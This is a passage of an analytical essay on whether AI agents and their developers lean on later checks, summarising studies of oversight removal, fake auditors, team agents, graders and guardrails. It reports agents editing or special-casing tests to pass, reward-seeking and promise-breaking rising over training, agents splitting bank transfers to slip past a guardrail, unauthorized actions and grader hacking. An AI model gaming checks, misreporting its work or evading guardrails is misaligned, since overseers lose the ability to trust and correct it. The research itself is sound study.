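Developers sometimes tell their models that other checks exist. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. It tells the models that they are not the only safeguard against misuse, since Anthropic and the businesses that build on Claude often have their own. Anthropic wants to discourage needless refusals, because a model that treated itself as the only safeguard might turn away many chemistry students to stop one poisoner.

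The reasoning is sound if the other safeguards work. Suppose they stop 90% of the harm that a model's answers would otherwise cause. Refusing then prevents only a tenth as much harm as it would without them, but it is just as unhelpful to honest users. But a model usually has no information about a particular business's safeguards.

This advice covers which requests to accept, not how carefully to do the work. A model could in principle extend it to its own mistakes and skip a test because a reviewer will probably run one. Experiments would be needed to find out whether models do this.

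### Taking a check away

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) examined what agents do when a check disappears. They took 157 records of agents using tools, none of which involved an attacker, and cut each off where the agent faced a risky decision. They then rewrote the scenarios to change one feature at a time, such as how many people an action would affect or whether anyone could undo it, which produced 1,249 test items. Twenty models wrote the next thought and action for each item, and a panel of three AI judges decided whether the action was safe. In a validation sample, a similar panel of five AI judges agreed with human raters on safety about 79% of the time.

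One feature was oversight, meaning how far someone could review or stop the action before it took effect. Shang and colleagues removed the review from 86 cases in which a model had originally acted safely, and 45 of the responses (52%) became unsafe. When they instead increased the number of people or things affected, 14 of 78 safe responses (18%) became unsafe.

Some worsening was likely anyway, because a response that starts out safe can only stay safe or get worse. The 18% is a rough guide to how much rewriting a scenario changes responses by itself, and 52% is well above that.

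An operator who relied on an inspector should start measuring her pins again once he leaves. The agents generally did not make up for a missing reviewer by taking more care. They could still have refused or proposed a safer way to reach the same goal, but they acted unsafely in about half the cases.

This is not evidence that adding a review makes agents careless. Safe behavior in the original scenarios often meant asking a person to confirm, and in the new version nobody was available to ask. In the case Shang and colleagues describe, models at first held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company. When the user authorized the sharing in advance and then became unavailable, the models sent the data. They may just have been following the user's instructions.

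Another difficulty is the scoring, which counted an action as safe if it avoided the risk or put a proper check in front of it. The same command might therefore be scored as safe where a confirmation prompt would stop it and unsafe where nothing would, even if the agent was just as careful.

### One auditor, or two who agree

An agent that expects a later review is in the same position as the lathe operator. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) simulated this with three models. Each model had to follow three linked facts through a log to find the right reference number, and every prompt also suggested a wrong one. In some prompts, the researchers told the model that one or more named AI auditors would evaluate the answer and correct any errors, although no auditors took part. When they named two or more auditors, they added that the auditors had all agreed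 on the wrong number.

Shehata and Li embedded the same kind of task in text from three existing tests of AI models, so only the surrounding text differed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Surrounding text | No auditor | One auditor, no stated view | Two auditors, agreed on the wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Research questions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
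| | Software issues | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Conversations | 52 | 51 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Research questions | 97 | 95 | 59 |
| | Software issues | 100 | 100 | 83 |
| | Conversations | 87 | 83 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | Research questions | 100 | 96 | 43 |
| | Software issues | 100 | 97 | 23 |
| | Conversations | 98 | 25 | 9 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed. Its perfect scores on two kinds of text could mean the task was too easy to reveal a small loss of care. On the conversations, however, it was right only about half the time without auditors, so its score could easily have fallen, but it did no worse with them.

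The other two models did much worse with two auditors. Shehata and Li call this cognitive loafing, but the auditors had already endorsed an answer, so the models were given an opinion as well as the promise of a later check. A model that repeats the auditors' answer is conforming to their opinion, and GPT-5.4 did this in 74% of its trials with software text. Its accuracy in those trials rose to 30% with three auditors and 37% with five, whereas loafing theory would predict less effort in a larger group. This comparison is only suggestive, because the mix of auditors changed along with their number.

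The condition with one auditor is much closer to factory inspection, because the model can expect the auditor to correct its errors but has no information about the auditor's views. Accuracy fell by no more than four points in eight of the nine comparisons, and none of those differences was statistically significant. On the conversations, Gemini's errors rose from 13% to 17%. Even if that rise was real, a reviewer who caught a quarter of the errors would more than offset it.

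GPT-5.4 was the exception. With conversation text, announcing a single auditor cut its accuracy from 98% to 25%, and a real auditor would have had to catch more than 97% of the errors to restore the original accuracy. The model adopted the suggested wrong number in only 7% of these trials, so it usually failed in some other way, which Shehata and Li describe as disengaging from the task. Accuracy was 37% when the named auditor was another GPT-5.4 and 10% when it was Claude. The model may have relied on the auditor. The announcement may also have confused it when it came with a long conversation, since the model lost only three or four points on the same kind of task with other text.

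### Shared responsibility

Agents that work in teams sometimes leave important checks undone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had agents write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on these data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

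Each team consisted of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, programs written by a team caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other Anthropic models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program and more likely to ignore or explain away a problem they found. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that this diffusion of responsibility accounts for much of the gap.

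Each coder had one piece of the program to write and nobody was assigned to test the whole, so this isn't quite the same as leaving mistakes to an inspector. Developers usually want an agent to stay within its task. One of the most reliable remedies made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and had the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

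In some teams, a reviewer had to approve each piece before its coder could finish. This did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasized safety. The coders may have relied on the reviewers, or the reviewers may have missed failures that appeared only when the pieces ran together. Counting the defects in each piece before review would help distinguish these explanations.

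In *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026), six agents handled successive steps in a simulated supply chain, and each could raise an alarm if the records looked wrong. Arslan told some agents that they alone were responsible for flagging problems, and told others that all the agents shared this responsibility. He had predicted that shared responsibility would do more harm as the number of companies in the chain grew, but neither of the two models he tested showed this effect.

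An exploratory analysis did find a small benefit from individual responsibility. Arslan calculated a score by taking the share of defective chains in which an agent raised an alarm and subtracting the share of sound chains in which one did. With individual responsibility, the score was 3.8 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini and 5.9 points higher for Claude Haiku 4.5. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the benefit was clear only with the most emphatic of three wordings. Similar wording about individual responsibility for documentation, a control, lowered the score by almost five points for both models. Small changes in wording evidently matter, and their effects don't always fit a theory of responsibility.

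The clearest sign of reliance in Arslan's work was in the second position, as it was among people. An AI auditor read the agents' reports and tried to name the step where a defect had entered. When none of the GPT-4.1 Mini agents had suggested the right step, the auditor found it only 4.1% of the time. Deleting only the line that gave each agent's suspicion raised this to 45.2%. But when an agent had suggested the right step, the deletion lowered the auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%.

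### Changing only the message

No published experiment seems to have measured the quality of agents' ordinary work while changing only whether they expect a review. Shehata and Li's test with a single auditor comes closest, but its task was to find one number, with a wrong answer planted in the prompt.

In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) changed only what they told agents about who was watching. In 100 debates about whether AI is conscious, GPT-5.2 agents that expected monitoring broadened their vocabulary more than agents that expected a passive audience. What agents are told about who is watching can therefore change how they write, but the debates had no correct answers, so the study couldn't measure whether it also changes how many mistakes they make.

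A better experiment would adapt the one proposed for people who submit AI-written code. The agent would attempt each coding task three times, and the experimenter would run hidden tests on the code exactly as the agent first submits it. The instructions would differ in one sentence. The experimenter would tell the agent either that the code goes straight into use, that a colleague will first review it and fix any problems, or that a strict reviewer will first find and fix nearly every defect. Each attempt would start without memory of the others, so the agent could not repeat its earlier answers, as Bertović's participants may have done.

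If agents rely on later checks, the first-pass defect rate should be lowest with no review and highest with strict review. If expecting scrutiny makes them more careful, the order should be reversed. Agents in the strict-review condition need to be told that the reviewer will fix the defects, because "strict" alone could also suggest a reviewer who rejects a lot of work.

That message might also make a model treat the task as a test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) altered models' internal representation of whether they were being tested, and this changed their behavior in ways that varied by model. A fourth message could say that researchers will read the code later but won't correct it. If agents made more mistakes when they expected someone to correct the code than when they expected someone only to read it, being watched could not explain the difference.

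The experimenter would again record which files the model opened and which tests it ran. The model's effort setting, which controls how much it reasons, should stay the same because *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that higher settings often lead to more verification. But more effort does not guarantee better work. In one of the paper's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting wrongly reported that its output met a numerical requirement, while a low-effort run passed.

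Asking the agents how responsible they felt would be a poor substitute for either measure, because in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), what agents said about responsibility had little connection with how they behaved.

Suppose an agent gets 20% of tasks wrong when it expects no review. With about 1,100 tasks, the experiment would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. About 80 tasks would be enough to detect a rise to 40%, the break-even point for a reviewer who catches half of the defects. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with several models, and again after major updates, because training against a grader may change how a model behaves when it expects a check.

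## Do the companies that build agents rely on later checks instead of better agents?

Companies that build coding agents check the agents' work during training, because the results determine what the agents learn. These checks could teach an agent to satisfy the checker instead of doing the job. After training, the companies also add filters that block harmful requests and actions, but the filters could hide an agent's faults from the people who can correct them.

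### How passing becomes the goal

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, each of them many times, and a grader, which may be a set of automated tests or another model, scores every attempt. The training program then adjusts the model to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Only the score affects the adjustment, so an attempt that passes the tests without doing the task counts as much as one that does the task.

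Suppose a model properly solves a task in a share q of its attempts and fakes a solution in a share k, and the grader catches a share c of the fakes. Fakes then make up

k(1 − c) / (q + k(1 − c))

of the attempts that the training reinforces. If the model fakes 10% of its attempts and the grader catches half of those, fakes are about 14% of the reinforced attempts on a task that the model solves 30% of the time. On a task it solves only 2% of the time, they are about 71%. Training on tasks that are too hard for the model is therefore especially likely to teach it to fake. A bad pin that gets past an inspector harms one customer, but a fake that gets past the grader also makes the next fake more likely.

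Tests can also reinforce honest mistakes. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes two repairs to Django, a set of tools for building websites. Django had a "flush" command that was supposed to send waiting text to its destination but didn't. One model, Devstral, fixed the command. Another, Qwen, left it broken and made Django send text every time it wrote something. The official test wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote again, and checked only whether any text had been sent, so both repairs passed. Qwen's repair also caused a crash with some kinds of output that had worked before. Nothing suggests that Qwen was trying to fool the test, but in training it would have earned the same score as Devstral.

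### Tests that contradict the instructions

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents pass tests that no honest solution could pass. They took programming tasks from two existing collections and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version they altered one expected answer, so a test might require 5 where the instructions implied 4. In the "conflicting" version they added a second test, so the same input had to give both 4 and 5. They told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass meant the agent had disobeyed.

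On 349 tasks drawn from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On 103 self-contained programming puzzles, it passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, as the programmers at Marick's "pathologically broken organization" did. One program counted how many times the test had called it and gave a different answer the second time.

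GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting puzzles fell from 92% with looser instructions to 1% with the strictest. But the loosest instructions told agents both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. An agent that passed may have been sincerely trying to follow one of those two instructions, so the results with strict instructions are better evidence of cheating.

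Agents also cheated less when they could stop. In the standard setup, an agent whose work failed the tests received the failures and had to try again. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting software tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The option worked much like the cord on Toyota's assembly line, although it reduced cheating far less in Claude Opus 4.1.

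All these models are old, but newer ones still cheat. In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR recorded a higher cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) summarizes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring them.

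### Does training make it worse?

ImpossibleBench can't show why agents cheat. They might have learned it from reinforcement, or picked up from human-written text that programmers care a lot about passing tests. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, looked for a change over the course of training.

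Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to observe, because a model that follows the grader's preferences and one that follows the user's behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful work. The researchers therefore trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which graders preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then wrote in the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preferences over the user's.

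They put the claims in training documents because a model that reads such a claim in its instructions may respond as if it is being tested. The documents also never described how AI models behave, so they gave the copies no example to imitate.

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from one reinforcement learning run of o3. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leaders, with no grader involved, the balance changed comparatively little.

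They also tested honesty. The model first had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish one coding task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished |
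|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A company that tested the model only in the first case could conclude that training had improved it.

The method gave similar results for models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. On one style choice, the ordinary version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the average shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

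This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking, but it comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The increase was smaller on more realistic programming exercises, and the evidence there was mixed. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so they were not the version of o3 that customers used. Højmark and colleagues warn that safety training may not fully solve the problem, since a reward-seeking model could learn what the safety graders reward without changing its aims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, recommends that companies audit checkpoints for reward-seeking during training and not only after release.

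### The agent and the pieceworker

A pieceworker at Springfield also had a reason to finish a part to suit the inspector. The inspector's verdict affected the worker's pay but not his knowledge of rifles, so he could still make the part as he had learned to if the inspector left. The grader's verdicts, however, shape the agent itself, and it keeps the resulting habits in jobs where nobody is grading it.

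Deming advised managers to depend less on inspection, but a company that uses reinforcement learning needs a grader, because the model learns from the scores. Money spent on a better grader is therefore also spent on a better agent. In a factory, by contrast, better gauges would help inspectors catch more bad pins but wouldn't make the operators more skilled. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI writes that it trained the model with reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas and built a shared platform for "environment quality checks", which presumably look for faults in the training tasks and their grading.

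### What a guardrail hides

A guardrail is a separate program that blocks an agent's prohibited actions. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested agents in a simulated bank that prohibited transfers above $1,000 and splitting larger sums to get around the limit. In some runs a guardrail blocked prohibited transfers, and in others the bank recorded them but let them through. In a third set of runs, the models had no tools and could only answer in text.

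Without tools, Meta's Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules. With tools and a guardrail, it attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of the scenarios that required some arithmetic. The guardrail blocked all of these attempts by design, so a count of completed violations would have been zero.

Yu and colleagues compare that 82% with the 41% of scenarios in which the same model completed a violation, and conclude that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the model's unsafe intentions. This doesn't follow, because the 41% comes from the runs in which nothing blocked the transfers. The gap may be an arithmetic error, since they ran 50 scenarios of each kind in each setting but give the comparison for 100, and 41 out of 50 is 82%. The blocked runs alone show that a guardrail can hide frequent attempts. The rates are little guide to how current agents behave, because both models in the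 study are old and the scenarios were meant to provoke failures.

One of their examples shows why hidden attempts matter. When asked to move $2,000, the agent with a guardrail tried to send the whole sum, and the guardrail stopped it. The agent without one sent $1,000 twice. A guardrail that only compared each transfer with the limit would have allowed both payments, so an agent willing to break the rule may get past it as soon as it tries another way.

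It is also much easier to detect a worse agent by counting attempts than by counting harmful actions. Suppose an agent attempts something prohibited in one of every 1,000 tasks, and the guardrail stops 99% of the attempts. Over 100,000 tasks, the company sees about 100 attempts and one harmful action. If the next version makes twice as many attempts, the company sees about 200 attempts and two harmful actions. The 100 extra attempts are very unlikely to be chance, whereas the one extra harmful action easily could be.

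A company that records the blocked attempts can use them to correct the agent, much as Shingo's successive checks sent a faulty piece back to the worker who made it. But if the company trains the agent to avoid being blocked, the guardrail becomes another grader. The AI models that Zhong and colleagues used to look for cheating in their agents' work caught 86% to 89% of it on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the larger software tasks. Training against such a monitor would discourage the cheating it caught and reinforce the rest. A company would therefore need a separate monitor, never used in training, to find out whether the agent had improved or had only become harder to catch.

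### Moonshot changes the training

In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that removing material about cyberattacks from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the increase. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of these measurements frank and unusual for a product launch.

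Moonshot could not depend on filters, because it planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. When the previous model came out, Forkast pointed out that users can quickly remove such a model's safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor them. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that the hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

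Moonshot's decision fits the idea that producers do more themselves when nobody will check after them. But it is only one case, and the company was also responding to growing public fear of AI-assisted hacking. Hacking skill is also not an ordinary defect, because the same knowledge helps people test the security of their own systems. Removing it from training takes it away from them too, while a filter could in principle block an attacker and still help a defender.

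### Anthropic does both

Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models, so it can use filters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was holding back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Anthropic evidently considers later checks important enough to delay a product. Amodei also announced in the essay that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Lotz (2026) also reported the training delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

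Amodei writes that preventing misuse of a model depends on its developers' safeguards, while keeping control of the model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back. On this view, a good filter against misuse does not reduce the need for careful training.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and assigned safeguards and security work to researchers who normally worked on initial training.

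Anthropic shifted people from building models to building protections. Much of the work those researchers left behind was probably aimed at making models more capable, not more careful, so the shift doesn't mean the company neglected the models' behavior. The incidents also happened in tests for which Anthropic had deliberately turned off the models' usual safeguards against hacking, which let it see behavior the safeguards might have blocked.

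An earlier change in policy looks more like a move toward later checks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds. It promised instead to put safeguards in place and publish safety evaluations. Anthropic's stated reason was that pausing alone could leave the lead to less careful developers. It did not cite confidence that safeguards made caution in training unnecessary. By September, Amodei was again arguing for restraint, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up.

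### Do filters replace careful training?

As Ye's model predicts, a filter weakens one incentive to train a better agent. If the filter already stops 90% of harmful answers, better training prevents only a tenth as much harm as it would without the filter. A company that looks only at harm might then reasonably decide that the training is not worth its cost.

The public record doesn't show that companies rely on later checks instead of building better agents. Moonshot changed its training, and Anthropic is working on filters and alignment together. But this evidence comes from the companies' own announcements, which don't show how much training work either company would have done without filters. The most useful figure would be how often each new model does something harmful with its filters turned off, compared between models released before and after the company strengthened its filters.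 That comparison would need careful interpretation, because models also become more capable between versions.

There is a strong argument for using both training and filters. If training makes a model refuse 90% of harmful requests and a filter stops 90% of the rest, one harmful request in 100 succeeds. Without the filter, the model would have to refuse 99% to do as well. The benefit shrinks if the tricks that fool the model also tend to fool the filter, but even a filter that stopped only half of the remaining requests would cut successful ones from ten in 100 to five. By the break-even formula, adding a filter that stops 90% of harmful answers leaves the public worse off only if the model becomes more than ten times as likely to give them. Companies can also usually update a filter faster than retrain a model.

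Misuse filters, however, don't catch ordinary bad work. They would not have stopped Qwen's faulty repair to Django, because the request was harmless. The next check on such a mistake is the customer's own reviewer, and if the reviewer fixes it without reporting it, the company that built the agent may never find out.

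## How can agents' work be reviewed without taking responsibility from its producer?

In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that adding a separate reviewer generally improved agents' work more per dollar than having agents check their own work. The history of factory inspection, by contrast, seems to favor self-checking.

### Seventeen ways to check an agent's work

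A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions and determines when its work is finished. Zhang and colleagues tried 17 ways of building checks into a harness, each with seven coding models. The tasks came from two standard tests. In Terminal-Bench, agents work by typing commands into a computer, and in SWE-bench Verified, they repair real software. Without added checks, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks.

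Two of the designs started with an instruction to the agent to run its work and fix what failed, placed in either its standing instructions or the user's request. Three sent reminders during the work, every few turns or after each edit. Eight sent a message when the agent tried to finish, with a request to reread its changes, a request to run them, or just a statement that the task was not complete. Some of these messages seemed to come from the user and others from an automated system. Two could arrive early, while the agent still had time for repairs.

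The last four designs used a critic, a separate, inexpensive model that started with no memory of the work. It saw either the agent's changes alone or the whole record of how the agent had made them. It based its checks on either the task's requirements alone or both the requirements and the agent's claims.

| Kind of check | Change on Terminal-Bench, in percentage points | Change on SWE-bench, in percentage points | Cost, as a multiple of no added check |
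|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 |
| Self-check at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | up to 1.76 |
| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 |

The agents could have checked their work more often. On Terminal-Bench, without reminders, they ran a recognizable check after only 6% to 14% of their edits before editing again. After a reminder that seemed to come from the user, they ran a check within two turns 58% to 72% of the time. But they often checked the wrong thing. One model confirmed that its database query gave the right results but overlooked the requirement that it run fast enough. Marick had noticed a similar weakness in programmers.

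Checking could also do damage. Qwen3.7-Max deleted a code repository to prepare for another test and lost a script that the task required. It failed the task, which it had passed without the instruction to check.

Every agent that tried to finish received a message that the task was not complete, whether its work was right or wrong. When the message seemed to come from the user, agents typically took another 12 to 19 steps, which is why these designs cost so much. Some agents found real mistakes during those steps.

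The critic could run the agent's program but not change it. In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern to find dates in lines containing an internet address. It tested the pattern and declared it finished. The critic tried a line with the date before the address, and the pattern missed the date. The harness sent this result back to the agent, which corrected the pattern and passed.

### Returning the work

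An inspector who only sorts good pins from bad does not help the operator make better ones. The critic's findings, like those from Shingo's successive checks, went back to the producer, who had to make the repair.

Zhang and colleagues did not test a critic that repaired the work itself or one that withheld its reasons, so their results can't separate the benefit of returning the findings from the benefit of a second look. The bare rejections are a poor comparison because they sent back good work as well as bad. The agents also seem to have had no warning that a critic would examine their work, so the experiment can't show whether they would take less care if they expected one.

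The critic's advantage is less certain on SWE-bench than on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench, one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, gained 14 to 21 points with the critic. The other six gained an average of only 1.9 to 4.8 points, compared with 6.7 from an early bare rejection. But the rejection designs cost about 50% more than having no added check, while the critic added almost nothing to the cost.

Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-VERIFIER* that constant self-checking wasn't worth its cost. When the model MiniMax-M2.7 proposed three possible actions at every step and chose among them itself, its cost more than tripled and its success rate stayed at about 75%. When a small separate model intervened on only 3.4% of steps, the success rate rose from 75.5% to 77.2% at 1.09 times the cost. That gain is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, and the cost figure excludes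 running the small model. A second coding model gained about as much, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

An operator who gets a bad pin back may also learn that her lathe has drifted. But an agent often starts its next task with no memory of the last one, so someone has to write the lesson down where the agent will read it, such as in the project's standing instructions. Otherwise a critic may keep sending back the same mistake.

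### Rules for people who submit agents' work

Several open-source projects now require the person who submits an agent's work to check it first. LLVM, which makes tools for turning source code into working programs, requires contributors to read and review everything a language model generated before they ask anyone else to. The contributor "is always the author and is fully accountable" and should be able to answer questions about the work. LLVM therefore counts a developer who invokes an agent as the author of the work rather than its reviewer. Some of Agarwal and colleagues' results could reverse depending on which way the developer is counted.

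LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* attributes the rule to a growing number of nuisance contributions during 2025. LLVM calls unreviewed AI output an "extractive contribution" because it leaves the reviewing to the maintainers. Under its "golden rule", a contribution should be worth more to the project than the work of reviewing it. LLVM also bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval.

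The rule requires the submitter to check the change first, but maintainers still have to notice when someone has skipped this step. They then post a standard reply asking the submitter to justify the change. If the submitter doesn't make the change more useful or easier to review, maintainers can ask moderators to lock the conversation.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* sets similar rules for contributions to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that a contribution meets the project's legal terms. That person must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An AI assistant that finds a bug must try to reproduce it, write and test a fix, and state plainly what it could not test. A maintainer can then see how thoroughly the work has been checked.

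The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* tell contributors not to submit anything they can't understand and defend. Maintainers may review generated work after other work, and may reject it without a detailed review if the submitter can't defend it. They may also suggest a better prompt instead of specific changes to the code. The *Tool-Generated Content Policy* for KiCad, which is circuit-board design software, similarly lets reviewers ask for a different approach instead of proposing specific changes, so in both projects reviewers can identify a problem and leave the submitter to solve it.

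The projects disagree about labels. LLVM wants contributors to disclose substantial use of AI. The disclosure is meant to help reviewers, not to track which parts of the code came from AI. The Linux kernel used to ask for an "Assisted-by" tag on each patch, or proposed change. Brauner (2026, *coding-assistants*) had the tag shortened to leave out the model's name, which he considered free advertising with little or no useful information. In October, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported that the kernel had dropped the requirement.

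Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but they agreed that this information could go in a cover letter instead of the permanent record of changes, according to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). *Corporate Linux* objects that nobody would readily be able to tell whether a later defect came from AI-written code. The change makes little difference to reviewers, but it makes it much harder to measure whether AI-written patches have become more defective.

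None of these projects seems to have published figures on whether its rules made submitters check more.

The best-known company sign-off rule, attributed to Amazon, may not exist. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, after outages in its online store. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. It said that in one of the outages an engineer had followed bad advice an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. Fortune (2026) reported that an early version of an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that the reference was deleted before the meeting, according to the Financial Times. Amazon did add mandatory peer review for access to production systems after a separate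 incident in its cloud business.

A sign-off rule like the one reported would take senior engineers' time. Its effect on junior engineers would depend on whom managers questioned after an outage. If they asked only the senior engineer why she had approved the change, she would be in the position of Juran's chief inspector. If the junior engineer also had to explain the change and repair it, he would have good reason to check it first.

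### Telling weaker care from better detection

Suppose a team's agents make 1,000 changes a quarter and a developer reviews each one. The team then adds an AI reviewer and logs how many defects the reviewers catch and how many they miss that users later report.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught in review | 40 | 90 |
| Escapes reported by users | 20 | 10 |

The reviewers are catching more and users are complaining less, so the new reviewer seems to be worth having. But the log doesn't show whether submitters have become less careful, because users don't report every escape. If they report a share r of them, the number of first-pass defects is

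defects caught + (escapes reported / r).

The same log then fits two very different histories.

| Share of escapes that users report | First-pass defects before | First-pass defects after | Catch rate before | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 100 | 67% | 90% |
| One in five | 140 | 140 | 29% | 64% |

If users report every defect that escapes review, the work reaching reviewers has two-thirds more defects than before. If users report one in five, the quality of that work hasn't changed and the team has only become better at finding defects. Escapes have halved in both cases, so customers would notice no difference.

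The team can tell the two histories apart by planting known defects in a sample of changes, much as Taylor's foreman did with his prepared lots of steel balls. The share of planted defects that reviewers find estimates their catch rate, and dividing the logged catches by that rate estimates the first-pass defects. Suppose reviewers found about two-thirds of the planted defects before the change and nine-tenths after it. With 40 catches before and 90 after, first-pass defects would have risen from about 60 to 100, so submitters have probably become less careful. Fifty planted defects in each quarter would be enough to tell these two histories apart, but not to detect a small loss of care.

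A team can interpret some logs without planting defects. If catches and reported escapes both rise or both fall, first-pass defects have moved in the same direction, as long as the number of changes and the share of escapes that users report stay the same. The log is hard to interpret when catches rise and reported escapes fall, as in the example, and a team would normally expect that pattern from a new reviewer.

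More first-pass defects could also come from harder tasks or a different model. The team should therefore keep both the agent's finished version and the developer's submitted version of each sampled change, and have an auditor look for defects in both. If the submitted versions have more defects than before but the agent's versions don't, the developer is fixing less.

The planted defects need to resemble real ones. If they are too easy to find, the team will overestimate its catch rate and underestimate the number of first-pass defects. Reusing defects that once reached customers biases both estimates the other way, because reviewers have already missed those defects. The team also has to remove every planted defect before release.

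### Reviewers that barely look

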